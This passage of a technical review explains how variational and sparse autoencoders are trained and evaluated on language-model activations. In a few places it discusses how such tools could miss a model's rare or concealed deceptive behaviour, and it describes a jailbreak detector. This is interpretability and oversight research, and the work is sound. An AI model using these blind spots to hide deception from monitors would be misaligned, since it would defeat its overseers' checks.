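To estimate the expectation, the training program draws one code $z$ per activation. Sampling the code directly would give no gradient with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the program uses the reparameterisation trick. It draws noise $\varepsilon_j$ from a standard normal distribution and computes $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$. The noise is now an input, so gradients can flow through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. After training, people generally use the means as the code.

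The KL term penalizes precision as well as size. A latent with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.81 nats to the penalty (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If its mean were 0, it would still add 1.81. The penalty is zero only for a latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which carries no information about the activation. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) say a noisy latent can carry at most about $\frac12\ln(1 + \mathrm{Var}(\mu)/\sigma^2)$ nats of information. If the mean has a variance of 1 across tokens, that is 2.31 nats for $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 0.35 for $\sigma = 1$. They hoped this limit would remove the distinctions between near-duplicate latents and leave a dictionary of more general ones.

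### The weight beta and posterior collapse

Higgins and colleagues introduced the weight $\beta$ in 2017, and a VAE with $\beta$ above 1 is usually called a β-VAE. To see why a larger weight might help with disentanglement, one can average the KL term over the dataset and split it into three parts:

$$\mathbb E_h\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(h; z) + \mathrm{TC} + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

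The middle part is the total correlation, so raising $\beta$ pushes the latents towards independence, but it also reduces the first part, the information that the code carries about the activation. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the MIG, therefore put the extra weight only on the total correlation. With a Gaussian prior, the rotation argument still applies to both versions.

If a latent reduces the reconstruction error by less than it increases the KL penalty, training moves it onto the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, which is called posterior collapse. For a single latent with a linear encoder and decoder, the latent survives only if the activations' variance along its direction exceeds $\beta\gamma$. This makes latents for rare properties likely to collapse, because rare properties contribute little variance. Suppose a property has strength 5 on one token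 in 10,000 and is absent otherwise. A model's deceptive answers might well be that rare. The property contributes a variance of about 25/10,000 = 0.0025, so with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$ its latent collapses, even though leaving it out increases the reconstruction loss by 1,250 nats on the one token where it occurs.

A collapsed latent is easy to detect because its average KL is close to zero. A common precaution is to start with a small $\beta$ and raise it gradually, so that the latents become useful before the KL penalty becomes large.

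If all the latents collapse in a VAE with a linear decoder, it produces the same reconstruction for every token, but a decoder that is itself a language model can ignore the latents. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) study an extreme case in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. They want a latent that represents the strategy behind a response, such as proof by induction or by contradiction, and their decoder starts out as the pretrained model whose responses it has to reproduce. Because the decoder can already do this without the latent, ignoring it is an optimal solution under the ELBO, and training starts very close to that solution.

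Their remedy uses a frozen copy of the original model to measure how surprising each token of a response is, and gives surprising tokens more weight in the reconstruction term. These tokens are often where the response commits to one strategy. They also divide the reconstruction term by the original model's average loss, so that the KL term competes with the fraction of the loss that the latent removes. On algorithmic tasks with known strategies, such as sorting and finding paths through a grid, the latents matched the strategies even though training used no strategy labels. However, these latents describe whole responses, not the activations behind them.

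### Why a Gaussian prior does not produce a sparse code

With every standard deviation fixed at 1, the KL term reduces to half the sum of the squared means. It equals 8 for both (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), although the first code has one active latent and the second has four. A penalty on the sum of absolute values, which many SAEs use, is 4 for the first code and 8 for the second.

When directions overlap, the Gaussian prior can even favour the denser code. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly with any of the codes below.

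| Code | Half the sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 0.5 | 1.71 |

The absolute-value penalty is lowest for the code with one active latent, while the squared penalty is lowest for the code with all three active, because squaring penalizes one large value more than several small ones. Dictionaries with more latents than dimensions always have overlapping directions, so this effect matters for any model that uses superposition.

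In a blog post on the work that led to the paper, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) report that the KL term alone was too weak to make the codes sparse, so they combined it with TopK, which keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each token. They also found that a larger KL weight made the codes denser.

### Sparse and structured priors

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its negative logarithm is proportional to $|z|$, so it is the natural counterpart of the absolute-value penalty. But the encoder's noise blunts the peak. If the prior and the encoder both use Laplace distributions of scale 1, the KL per latent is

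$$|\mu| + e^{-|\mu|} - 1.$$

This grows like $|\mu|$ for large means, but near zero it is approximately $\mu^2/2$, the same as for the Gaussian. Small values therefore shrink without reaching zero, so identifying inactive latents requires choosing a threshold.

A spike-and-slab prior allows exact zeros. Each latent is zero with probability $1 - \rho$ (the spike) and otherwise follows a normal distribution (the slab). Variational Sparse Coding, a 2019 method by Tonolini and colleagues, uses such a prior in a VAE. The encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a probability $\omega_j$ that the latent is active. With a single standard normal slab for every latent, the KL term is

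$$\sum_j \Big[\omega_j\,\tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2\big) + \omega_j \ln\frac{\omega_j}{\rho} + (1-\omega_j)\ln\frac{1-\omega_j}{1-\rho}\Big].$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, switching a latent on with certainty costs $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, whatever its value. Switching it off costs 0.01. The example codes from above now cost different amounts:

| Penalty | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
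|---|---|---|
| Gaussian prior | 8 | 8 |
| Absolute values | 4 | 8 |
| Laplace prior | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Spike-and-slab prior, $\rho = 0.01$ | 12.6 | 26.4 |

*Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies this kind of encoder outside language modelling, points out two difficulties. First, someone has to choose $\rho$, which sets the expected L0. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a value of 0.01 means about 164 are active. Second, the draw that decides whether a latent is active is binary, so the reparameterisation trick for normal distributions doesn't work on it. The usual solution is to replace the draw with a smooth approximation during training.

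Structured priors address another weakness of the standard normal prior, its assumption that factors are independent. In the earlier weapons example, topic and refusal have a correlation of 0.8. A researcher can put that correlation into the prior's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the part of the KL term that depends on the means becomes $\frac12\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This part is 0.56 for the code (1, 1), in which topic and refusal agree, and 5 for (1, −1). Under the independent prior, it is 1 for both codes.

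The right structure is hard to know in advance. If training fits $\Sigma$ freely along with the dictionary, any invertible linear mixture of the latents gives the activations the same probability, provided the dictionary and $\Sigma$ change to match. So the structure has to come from outside the activations, as in the identifiable VAEs whose prior depends on the source of each text.

Researchers can also encourage independence between latents without a prior. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that sparsity penalties usually apply to one input at a time, which doesn't stop a latent from being active on a large share of inputs. Their autoencoder rounds each latent to 0 or 1, and they penalise the entropy of the codes over a whole batch. They report that this avoids dense latents and yields more interpretable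 ones than the other methods they tried.

### Adding a variational part to a TopK autoencoder

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Baker and Li compared a TopK SAE with the same SAE plus a Gaussian encoder and a KL term. Both had 2,048 latents and decomposed the residual stream at layer 0 of Pythia-70M. (The blog post names a different model, the one-layer transformer GELU-1L.) The variational version explained less of the activations' variance, and replacing the activations with its reconstructions worsened the language model's text predictions more. It also had many more dead latents (ones that are never active). Inspecting individual latents showed no gain in interpretability.

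The variational version did better on two ablation-based scores, though the reliability of these scores is in doubt. *Spurious correlation removal* tests whether ablating a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether ablating the latents for one class degrades the probe for that class without affecting the others. Baker and Li think these gains probably come from the smaller number of live latents rather than better organisation, and they conclude that variational methods are not a promising direction for SAEs.

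The paper's figure for dead latents is hard to trust. The paper reports that the variational version has 82% fewer live latents than the ordinary SAE, based on counts of 1,227 and 6,970. The second count is more than three times the size of the dictionary, so it can't be a number of latents.

A bigger problem is that the "variational" SAE in the 2025 experiments was probably just a TopK SAE with a squared penalty. In a revised version of the paper, Baker and Li explain that their released code never samples when the standard deviation is fixed at 1, as it was in those experiments. They confirm the equivalence on GELU-1L, with 2,048 latents, $K = 256$ and 13 training runs per configuration. Once five implementation details matched, such as how the decoder's weights were initialized, the two designs differed by only 0.0003 in the share of variance explained.

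This time the squared penalty did not seem to kill latents. In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of latents were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all were used equally. With the penalty, almost none were that rarely active. This fits the arithmetic above, since squaring favours spreading activity over many latents. However, the penalty worsened reconstruction, lowering the share of variance explained from 0.900 to 0.846.

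Baker and Li then switched the sampling on and let the encoder learn its standard deviations. The share of variance explained fell to 0.329 with $\beta = 0.0001$, and to zero by $\beta = 0.01$. Removing the KL term raised the share only to 0.351, so the noise caused nearly all of the drop. The noise disrupted TopK's selection because many latents have almost equal values. The typical gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, and the noise was 80 to 540 times that size. When the researchers encoded the same activation twice, only about 50 of the 256 selected latents matched, compared with 32 by chance.

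These experiments used the first layer of a tiny model, and each token activated an eighth of the latents, which is not very sparse. They are good evidence against adding Gaussian noise before a hard selection rule, because the reason for the failure is clear and doesn't depend much on model size. They provide little evidence about VAEs with sparse priors. A spike-and-slab encoder, for instance, decides whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, so noise in the strength would not change the selection.

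### Using the encoder's variance as a gate

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, combine the two kinds of autoencoder differently. They first prove that each has a weakness.

SAE training can get stuck in local minima. The paper considers a simplified SAE whose decoder directions are known and perpendicular, so only the scale of each direction remains to be learned. For some activations of dimension $d$, this SAE's loss has $2^d$ local minima under any of the usual sparsity penalties. In the same setting, the loss of the paper's variational autoencoder has only one, apart from flips of sign, because averaging over the encoder's noise smooths out the others.

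The weakness of VAEs is that the same latents tend to be active on every input. An unused latent in a VAE takes random values with a standard deviation of 1 instead of staying at zero. With a linear decoder, this noise adds $\sigma_j^2\|w_j\|^2/2\gamma$ to the loss, where $w_j$ is the latent's direction. For a direction of length 1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 50 nats on every token that doesn't use the latent. The simplest way to avoid this penalty is to shrink $w_j$ to zero, but that removes the latent for all tokens, including the few that need it. Lu and colleagues prove that on some datasets, even the best VAE solution uses the wrong number of latents for some inputs.

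Their hybrid, VAEase, multiplies each latent by a gate before decoding:

$$\tilde z_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\, z_j.$$

An idle latent with $\sigma_j = 1$ becomes exactly zero, so its noise never reaches the decoder. A latent with $\sigma_j = 0.05$ passes through at 95% of its value. The encoder can set the gate separately for each token without extra parameters. In the earlier example, the latent for the rare property would no longer increase the loss on the 9,999 tokens without the property, so it would be worth keeping.

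Lu and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of small $\gamma$, if the data lie on several low-dimensional surfaces, the best VAEase solution uses as many latents on each surface as the surface has dimensions. They checked this on synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents on the three subspaces, while the ordinary VAE used 13 on each, close to their combined dimension of 12. An SAE with an absolute-value penalty used between 8 and 11. The theorem only fixes the number of active latents, so the four latents for a subspace could still be rotated mixtures of the true factors.

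The real activations were about 2.1 million 512-dimensional vectors from a middle layer of a Pythia model. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, absolute-value penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase performs best on both measures, and the plain VAE performs worst. But every model had only 300 latents for 512 dimensions, too few to separate features in superposition, and this experiment can't establish whether the advantage would hold with 16,384 latents. The researchers also tested only one setting of each SAE, tuned to roughly match the VAE's reconstruction error. They did not examine what the latents respond to, which they call outside the scope of their work. VAEase looks like the most promising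 variational method here, but the evidence so far concerns compression rather than disentanglement.

### Latents inferred from text

Many VAEs in language research encode text rather than another model's activations. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes Optimus, which uses BERT to encode a sentence into a latent code and GPT-2 to reconstruct the sentence from that code. The code can help control the new sentence, but it doesn't explain how another model wrote the original.

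*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a way to encode a model's activations into "sparse, disentangled latent dimensions", but the method's input is text that the model wrote. The paper applies it to six language models, including GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't access. One copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reads a sentence of a mathematical solution and outputs 14,336 latents, of which the largest 512 are kept. A second copy learns to regenerate the sentence from those 512. Training maximises the ELBO with a Gaussian prior, and the sparsity comes from the cap of 512.

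Liu and colleagues justify the substitution by showing that the second copy closely reproduces the studied models' outputs. On two sets of mathematics problems, its token probabilities had a KL divergence of about 1.6 from those of Qwen3-8B, where 0 would be a perfect match. But even a perfect match would not show that the two models compute their answers the same way. UniCog also assigns the same latents to the same text, no matter which model wrote it or why. It therefore cannot detect that a model is concealing something if the answer reads like an honest one, which is the case for which safety researchers want to look at activations.

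The latents carry some information about the quality of an answer. On average, they were 1.1 to 2 times as strong in wrong solutions as in correct ones, and Liu and colleagues used this difference to choose among several sampled answers. For GPT-4o, this raised the average accuracy on four benchmarks from 46.0% for a single answer to 53.5%, compared with 49.2% for majority voting and 51.4% for a method that has another model check each answer. Most of the lead over the checking method comes from one 30-problem competition, where the scores of 20.0% and 13.3% differ by two problems. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure disentanglement with DCI, the MIG or any similar score, because no dataset labels the abilities behind each step of a solution.

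Safety researchers seem to have made little use so far of VAEs trained directly on language model activations. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that uses an autoencoder, though apparently not a variational one. The researchers first train a classifier at each layer to distinguish safe from unsafe inputs. They then train the autoencoder to reconstruct the classifiers' outputs for safe inputs only, so that a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. This can flag kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, but the autoencoder receives only one safety score per layer, so it cannot use any property of the activations that the classifiers ignore.

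## Training a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a VAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no prior and adds no noise to its latents. Researchers have found several ways to keep its code sparse, but the rest of the procedure is much the same each time:

1. Choose a language model, a layer and a site within the layer.
2. Run the model on a large amount of text, then collect and normalise the activations.
3. Set the number of latents and the target L0.
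4. Train the encoder and decoder.
5. During training, revive latents that have stopped activating.
6. Put the reconstructed activations back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

### Choosing and collecting activations

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, or on the output of an attention or MLP layer to see what that layer contributes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and about three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. A layer too close to the end may be a poor choice. In a small Pythia model, Cunningham and colleagues found that in early layers SAE latents were much easier to describe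 than other directions, but in the last layer they were barely easier. They note that their automatic method of describing latents may work less well there.

The training text matters too, because an SAE can't learn a latent for something that never appears in it. Gao and colleagues fed the models only 64 tokens at a time and acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. Text this short would miss deception that develops over a long conversation, for example.

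Storing activations can be a problem. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a billion activation vectors at two bytes per number take up 4.6 terabytes. Some researchers therefore generate activations during training and discard them after use.

Before training, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates and scale the activation to length 1. Otherwise, tokens with very long activations, especially those at the start of a text, would dominate the squared error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead scales the whole dataset by a single number, and reports that the same training settings then work fairly reliably across models and layers.

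### How many latents, and how many active

A larger dictionary has room for more features and leaves less reconstruction error. So does a higher L0. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of various sizes on GPT-4 activations, with exactly $K$ of $n$ latents active per token, and fitted this formula to the error:

$$L(n,K) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln K - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln K\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln K}.$$

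An error of 1 would be no better than always predicting the average activation. For two dictionary sizes and two values of $K$, the formula gives:

| | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 active | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 128 active | 0.34 | 0.28 |

Quadrupling the number of active latents reduces the error slightly more than multiplying the total number of latents by eight. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so with 32 active latents, no dictionary, however large, would get the error below 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

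In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries were also generally more likely to contain a latent that matched one of 61 known properties, and simple text patterns described their latents better. But larger dictionaries take more compute to train. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the dictionary requires 57% more tokens. Each token also takes about twice as much compute to process, so total training compute roughly triples.

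Leask and colleagues found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's latents represent new concepts (cited in Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The rest represent old concepts more sparsely, which can split a broad concept into narrow ones or leave gaps in it. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent but wouldn't help explain any of them.

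The best L0 depends on what the SAE is for. A low L0 makes latents easier to describe. With a higher L0, ablating a latent in GPT-2 small affected a smaller share of the possible output tokens. As L0 rose, the latents' match with known properties first improved and then worsened. At an L0 of 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions, the code was largely no longer sparse, with many latents active on a large share of tokens.

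Nobody knows how many features are active on a given token, so researchers usually train several SAEs at different sparsity levels and compare them. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs with average L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. A researcher would probably start near the low end to interpret the latents, or near the high end to run the model on reconstructed activations.

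### The loss, and why it shrinks latents

The standard early design comes from Bricken and colleagues:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned centre $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds it back. Unlike in Cunningham and colleagues' simpler version, the encoder and decoder have separate matrices, so the two directions of a latent can differ, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. Training minimises

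$$\mathcal L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' absolute values, again serves as a proxy for the number of active latents. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues keep every direction at length 1.

The L1 penalty also makes active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is involved, and the activation lies a distance $a$ along its direction. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is

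$$(a - z)^2 + 0.4\,|z|.$$

For positive $z$, the derivative is $2(z - a) + 0.4$, which is zero at $z = a - 0.2$. So when $a = 1$, the best value of the latent is 0.8, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the exact answer, $z = 1$. When $a = 0.1$, the formula would give −0.1, so the best allowed value is 0. The penalty is meant to remove weak activity like this, but it also lowers every latent that stays active by 0.2, so a strength of 0.3 falls to 0.1.

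One way to correct the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty is to scale the latents up after training. Gao and colleagues tested a more thorough correction by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searching for the activation strengths that minimized reconstruction error. For SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the strengths tended to rise, as expected, and the error fell, but it remained higher than for SAEs trained without the penalty. The penalty must therefore also lead to worse decoder directions or a worse choice of active latents.

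### Separating selection from strength

Gated SAEs address shrinkage by giving the encoder two outputs for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compute a gate value $\pi_i$ and a strength $m_i$, and set

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i) & \text{if } \pi_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

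A latent is active when its gate value is positive, and a separate output gives its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it can shrink them without shrinking the strengths. No gradient passes back through the on-off gate, so the loss includes a third term that trains the gate values alone to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The gate values and strengths use the same encoder directions up to scale, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

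The third term makes each training step take 50% more compute, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs in their comparison 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still reconstructed better at the same L0 at every site they tested in three models, the largest being Gemma-7B. They typically needed about half as many active latents for similar accuracy, and their reconstructions were no longer systematically too short. Raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found little difference in interpretability. On a scale from 0 (uninterpretable) to 2 (interpretable), the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

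JumpReLU SAEs do the same job with a single encoder output and a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Above the threshold, the value passes through unchanged. Below it, the latent is zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine this with a penalty of $\lambda$ for every active latent, whatever its strength. In the one-latent example, a charge of 0.04 makes the latent worth keeping whenever $a^2 > 0.04$, so the cut-off is again 0.2, but now without shrinkage:

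| True strength $a$ | With penalty $0.4\,\lvert z\rvert$ | With a charge of 0.04 if active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

But this penalty is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a single activation, but it does change the average loss over many activations, because some values lie close to the threshold. Raising the threshold switches off the latents just above it, which lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ for each one but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The training program estimates the net effect from the values within a narrow window around the threshold, then moves the threshold in the direction that lowers the loss.

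A JumpReLU SAE takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary one, but the researcher has to choose the width of the window and the starting thresholds. The researcher also can't predict L0 from $\lambda$ before training. One can train with several values of $\lambda$ and pick the SAE whose L0 is closest to the target, or replace the penalty with $\lambda(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, training each with about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than Gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. Human raters found the latents of all three similarly interpretable. Latents that are active on over 10% of tokens tend to be harder to interpret. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of these than Gated SAEs did, but still fewer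 than 80, or less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

### Keeping the largest latents

TopK, the rule from the variational experiments above, keeps the $K$ largest latents for each token, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $K$. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the loss is only the squared reconstruction error. Without a penalty pulling the latents' strengths down, there is no shrinkage. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which examines how language models reason, uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage.

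On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed better than the L1 design at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its advantage over the L1 design grew with dictionary size. But selecting the largest values requires a partial sort, and every token gets exactly $K$ latents, regardless of how many would be useful. The SAE also becomes tuned to its training value of $K$, so keeping substantially more latents later increases the error. Adding a second reconstruction loss with $4K$ latents and an eighth of the weight largely fixes this but slightly increases the error at $K$ itself.

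Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the fixed number by sharing the budget across a batch of tokens. Suppose $K = 2$ and the batch has two tokens:

- The first token has latent values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05.
- The second has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

TopK keeps two values from each token, including the 0.1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, which gives the first token one active latent and the second three. On GPT-2 small, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few included the marker at the start of each text, which contains little information.

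A latent's activity shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the average, over many batches, of the smallest value kept in each batch. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. Its L0 can drift from the target on text unlike the training data.

In their comparison, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every $K$, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at $K = 16$, the sparsest of the three settings. They did not assess interpretability. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with such a threshold for all of its SAEs.

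In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) vary the number of active latents according to the text's predicted complexity. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activations. A higher predicted rating allows more active latents, and in one example with Pythia-160M the number ranged from 103 to 394. They report better reconstruction than SAEs with fixed sparsity. The method assumes that texts GPT-4.1-mini rates as more complex need more latents, and on Pythia-70M the probe's correlation with the ratings was only 0.72.

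Each method tends to rank at or near the top in the paper that introduces it, so the exact ranking deserves little trust. All of these designs clearly improve on the L1 penalty. Ease of use is probably a better reason to choose one over another than small differences in error, particularly since the human raters saw so little difference between the latents.

### One activation by hand

This example uses a small TopK SAE with $K = 2$ and a dictionary of four directions of length 1 in three dimensions. The encoder and decoder use the same directions. The activation is $h = (3, 1.5, 2)$, and the learned centre is $(1, 1, 1)$, which is also the average activation. Subtracting the centre from $h$ leaves $(2, 0.5, 1)$.

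| Latent | Direction | Encoder value | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to get (2.96, 1.28, 0), then adds the centre to get $\hat h = (3.96, 2.28, 1)$. The squared error is 0.96² + 0.78² + 1² = 2.53. The activation's squared distance from the average is 2² + 0.5² + 1² = 5.25, so the SAE explains 1 − 2.53/5.25 = 52% of that squared distance.

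This result is poor partly because latents 1 and 4 overlap and the encoder counts the shared part twice. Changing their strengths to 1.625 and 0.625 would raise the figure to 81%. Choosing latents 1 and 3 instead, with strengths of 2 and 1, would raise it to 95%. Training improves the result by adjusting both the encoder and the dictionary, but an encoder that makes one linear pass can't always find the best combination.

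For a whole dataset, the explained variance is 1 minus the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the squared distances. If a second token has a squared distance of 20 and an error of 1, the explained variance for both tokens together is 1 − 3.53/25.25 = 86%. The longer activation dominates the result, and scaling every activation to length 1 prevents this.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction loss instead of the rule for selecting latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into nested parts consisting of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each part has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and the loss adds up the five errors:

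$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m} \big\|h - \hat h_{1:m}\big\|^2.$$

BatchTopK decides which latents are active, as before. The nesting is meant to keep general latents active on the specific cases they cover. Suppose a comma adds two perpendicular directions of length 1 to the activation, one for punctuation and one for commas. An ordinary SAE uses one active latent instead of two by learning a single direction for the sum, so its punctuation latent is inactive on commas. In a Matryoshka SAE with the punctuation latent in the first part and the comma latent in a later one, leaving the punctuation latent inactive on a comma raises the first part's squared error from 1 to 2.

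Training a Matryoshka SAE with five parts took about 50% longer. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but its general latents had far fewer gaps. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved or at least preserved nearly all of its quality scores, whereas other designs often got worse. The Matryoshka design is therefore attractive for large dictionaries that people intend to search. However, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nothing in the method guarantees that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every L0.

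### Reviving dead latents

A latent that is inactive on every token receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can't recover by itself. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by periodically giving dead latents new starting values. Gao and colleagues instead add a second task during training. They take the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct, and have the dead latents with the highest encoder values (typically 512 of them) try to reconstruct it:

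$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \big\|(h - \hat h) - \hat e\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat e$ is the dead latents' reconstruction. This loss has a weight of about 1/32 and adds roughly 10% to the computation. It gives dead latents a gradient again and moves them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary misses. Initializing each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction also helps. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in the largest SAE were dead.

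The 10-million-token limit can be a problem for safety work because a latent for a behaviour that occurs once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead, even if it worked perfectly. The second task would then keep training it to represent something else.

### Running the model on reconstructed activations

Explained variance treats all parts of an activation alike, but the 28% that an SAE misses might matter more to the model than the 72% it captures. To check, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much the next-token loss rises. They often report the result as loss recovered:

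$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with activation set to zero} - \text{original loss}}.$$

This score can make an SAE look better than it is, because setting the residual stream to zero makes the model's predictions far worse. If the original loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The compute comparison is more informative, and it suggests that the SAE fails to reconstruct a good deal of information that the model uses.

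### The scale reached

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on the activations of a one-layer model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of these latents were alive. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 was less than half the size of the Claude dictionary but had more live latents, almost 15 million. It was still improving when they stopped training it for lack of computing power.

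| Dictionary | Language model | Latents | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, largest | One-layer transformer | 131,072 | 8 billion |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 8 billion |
| BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 1 billion |
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 500 million |

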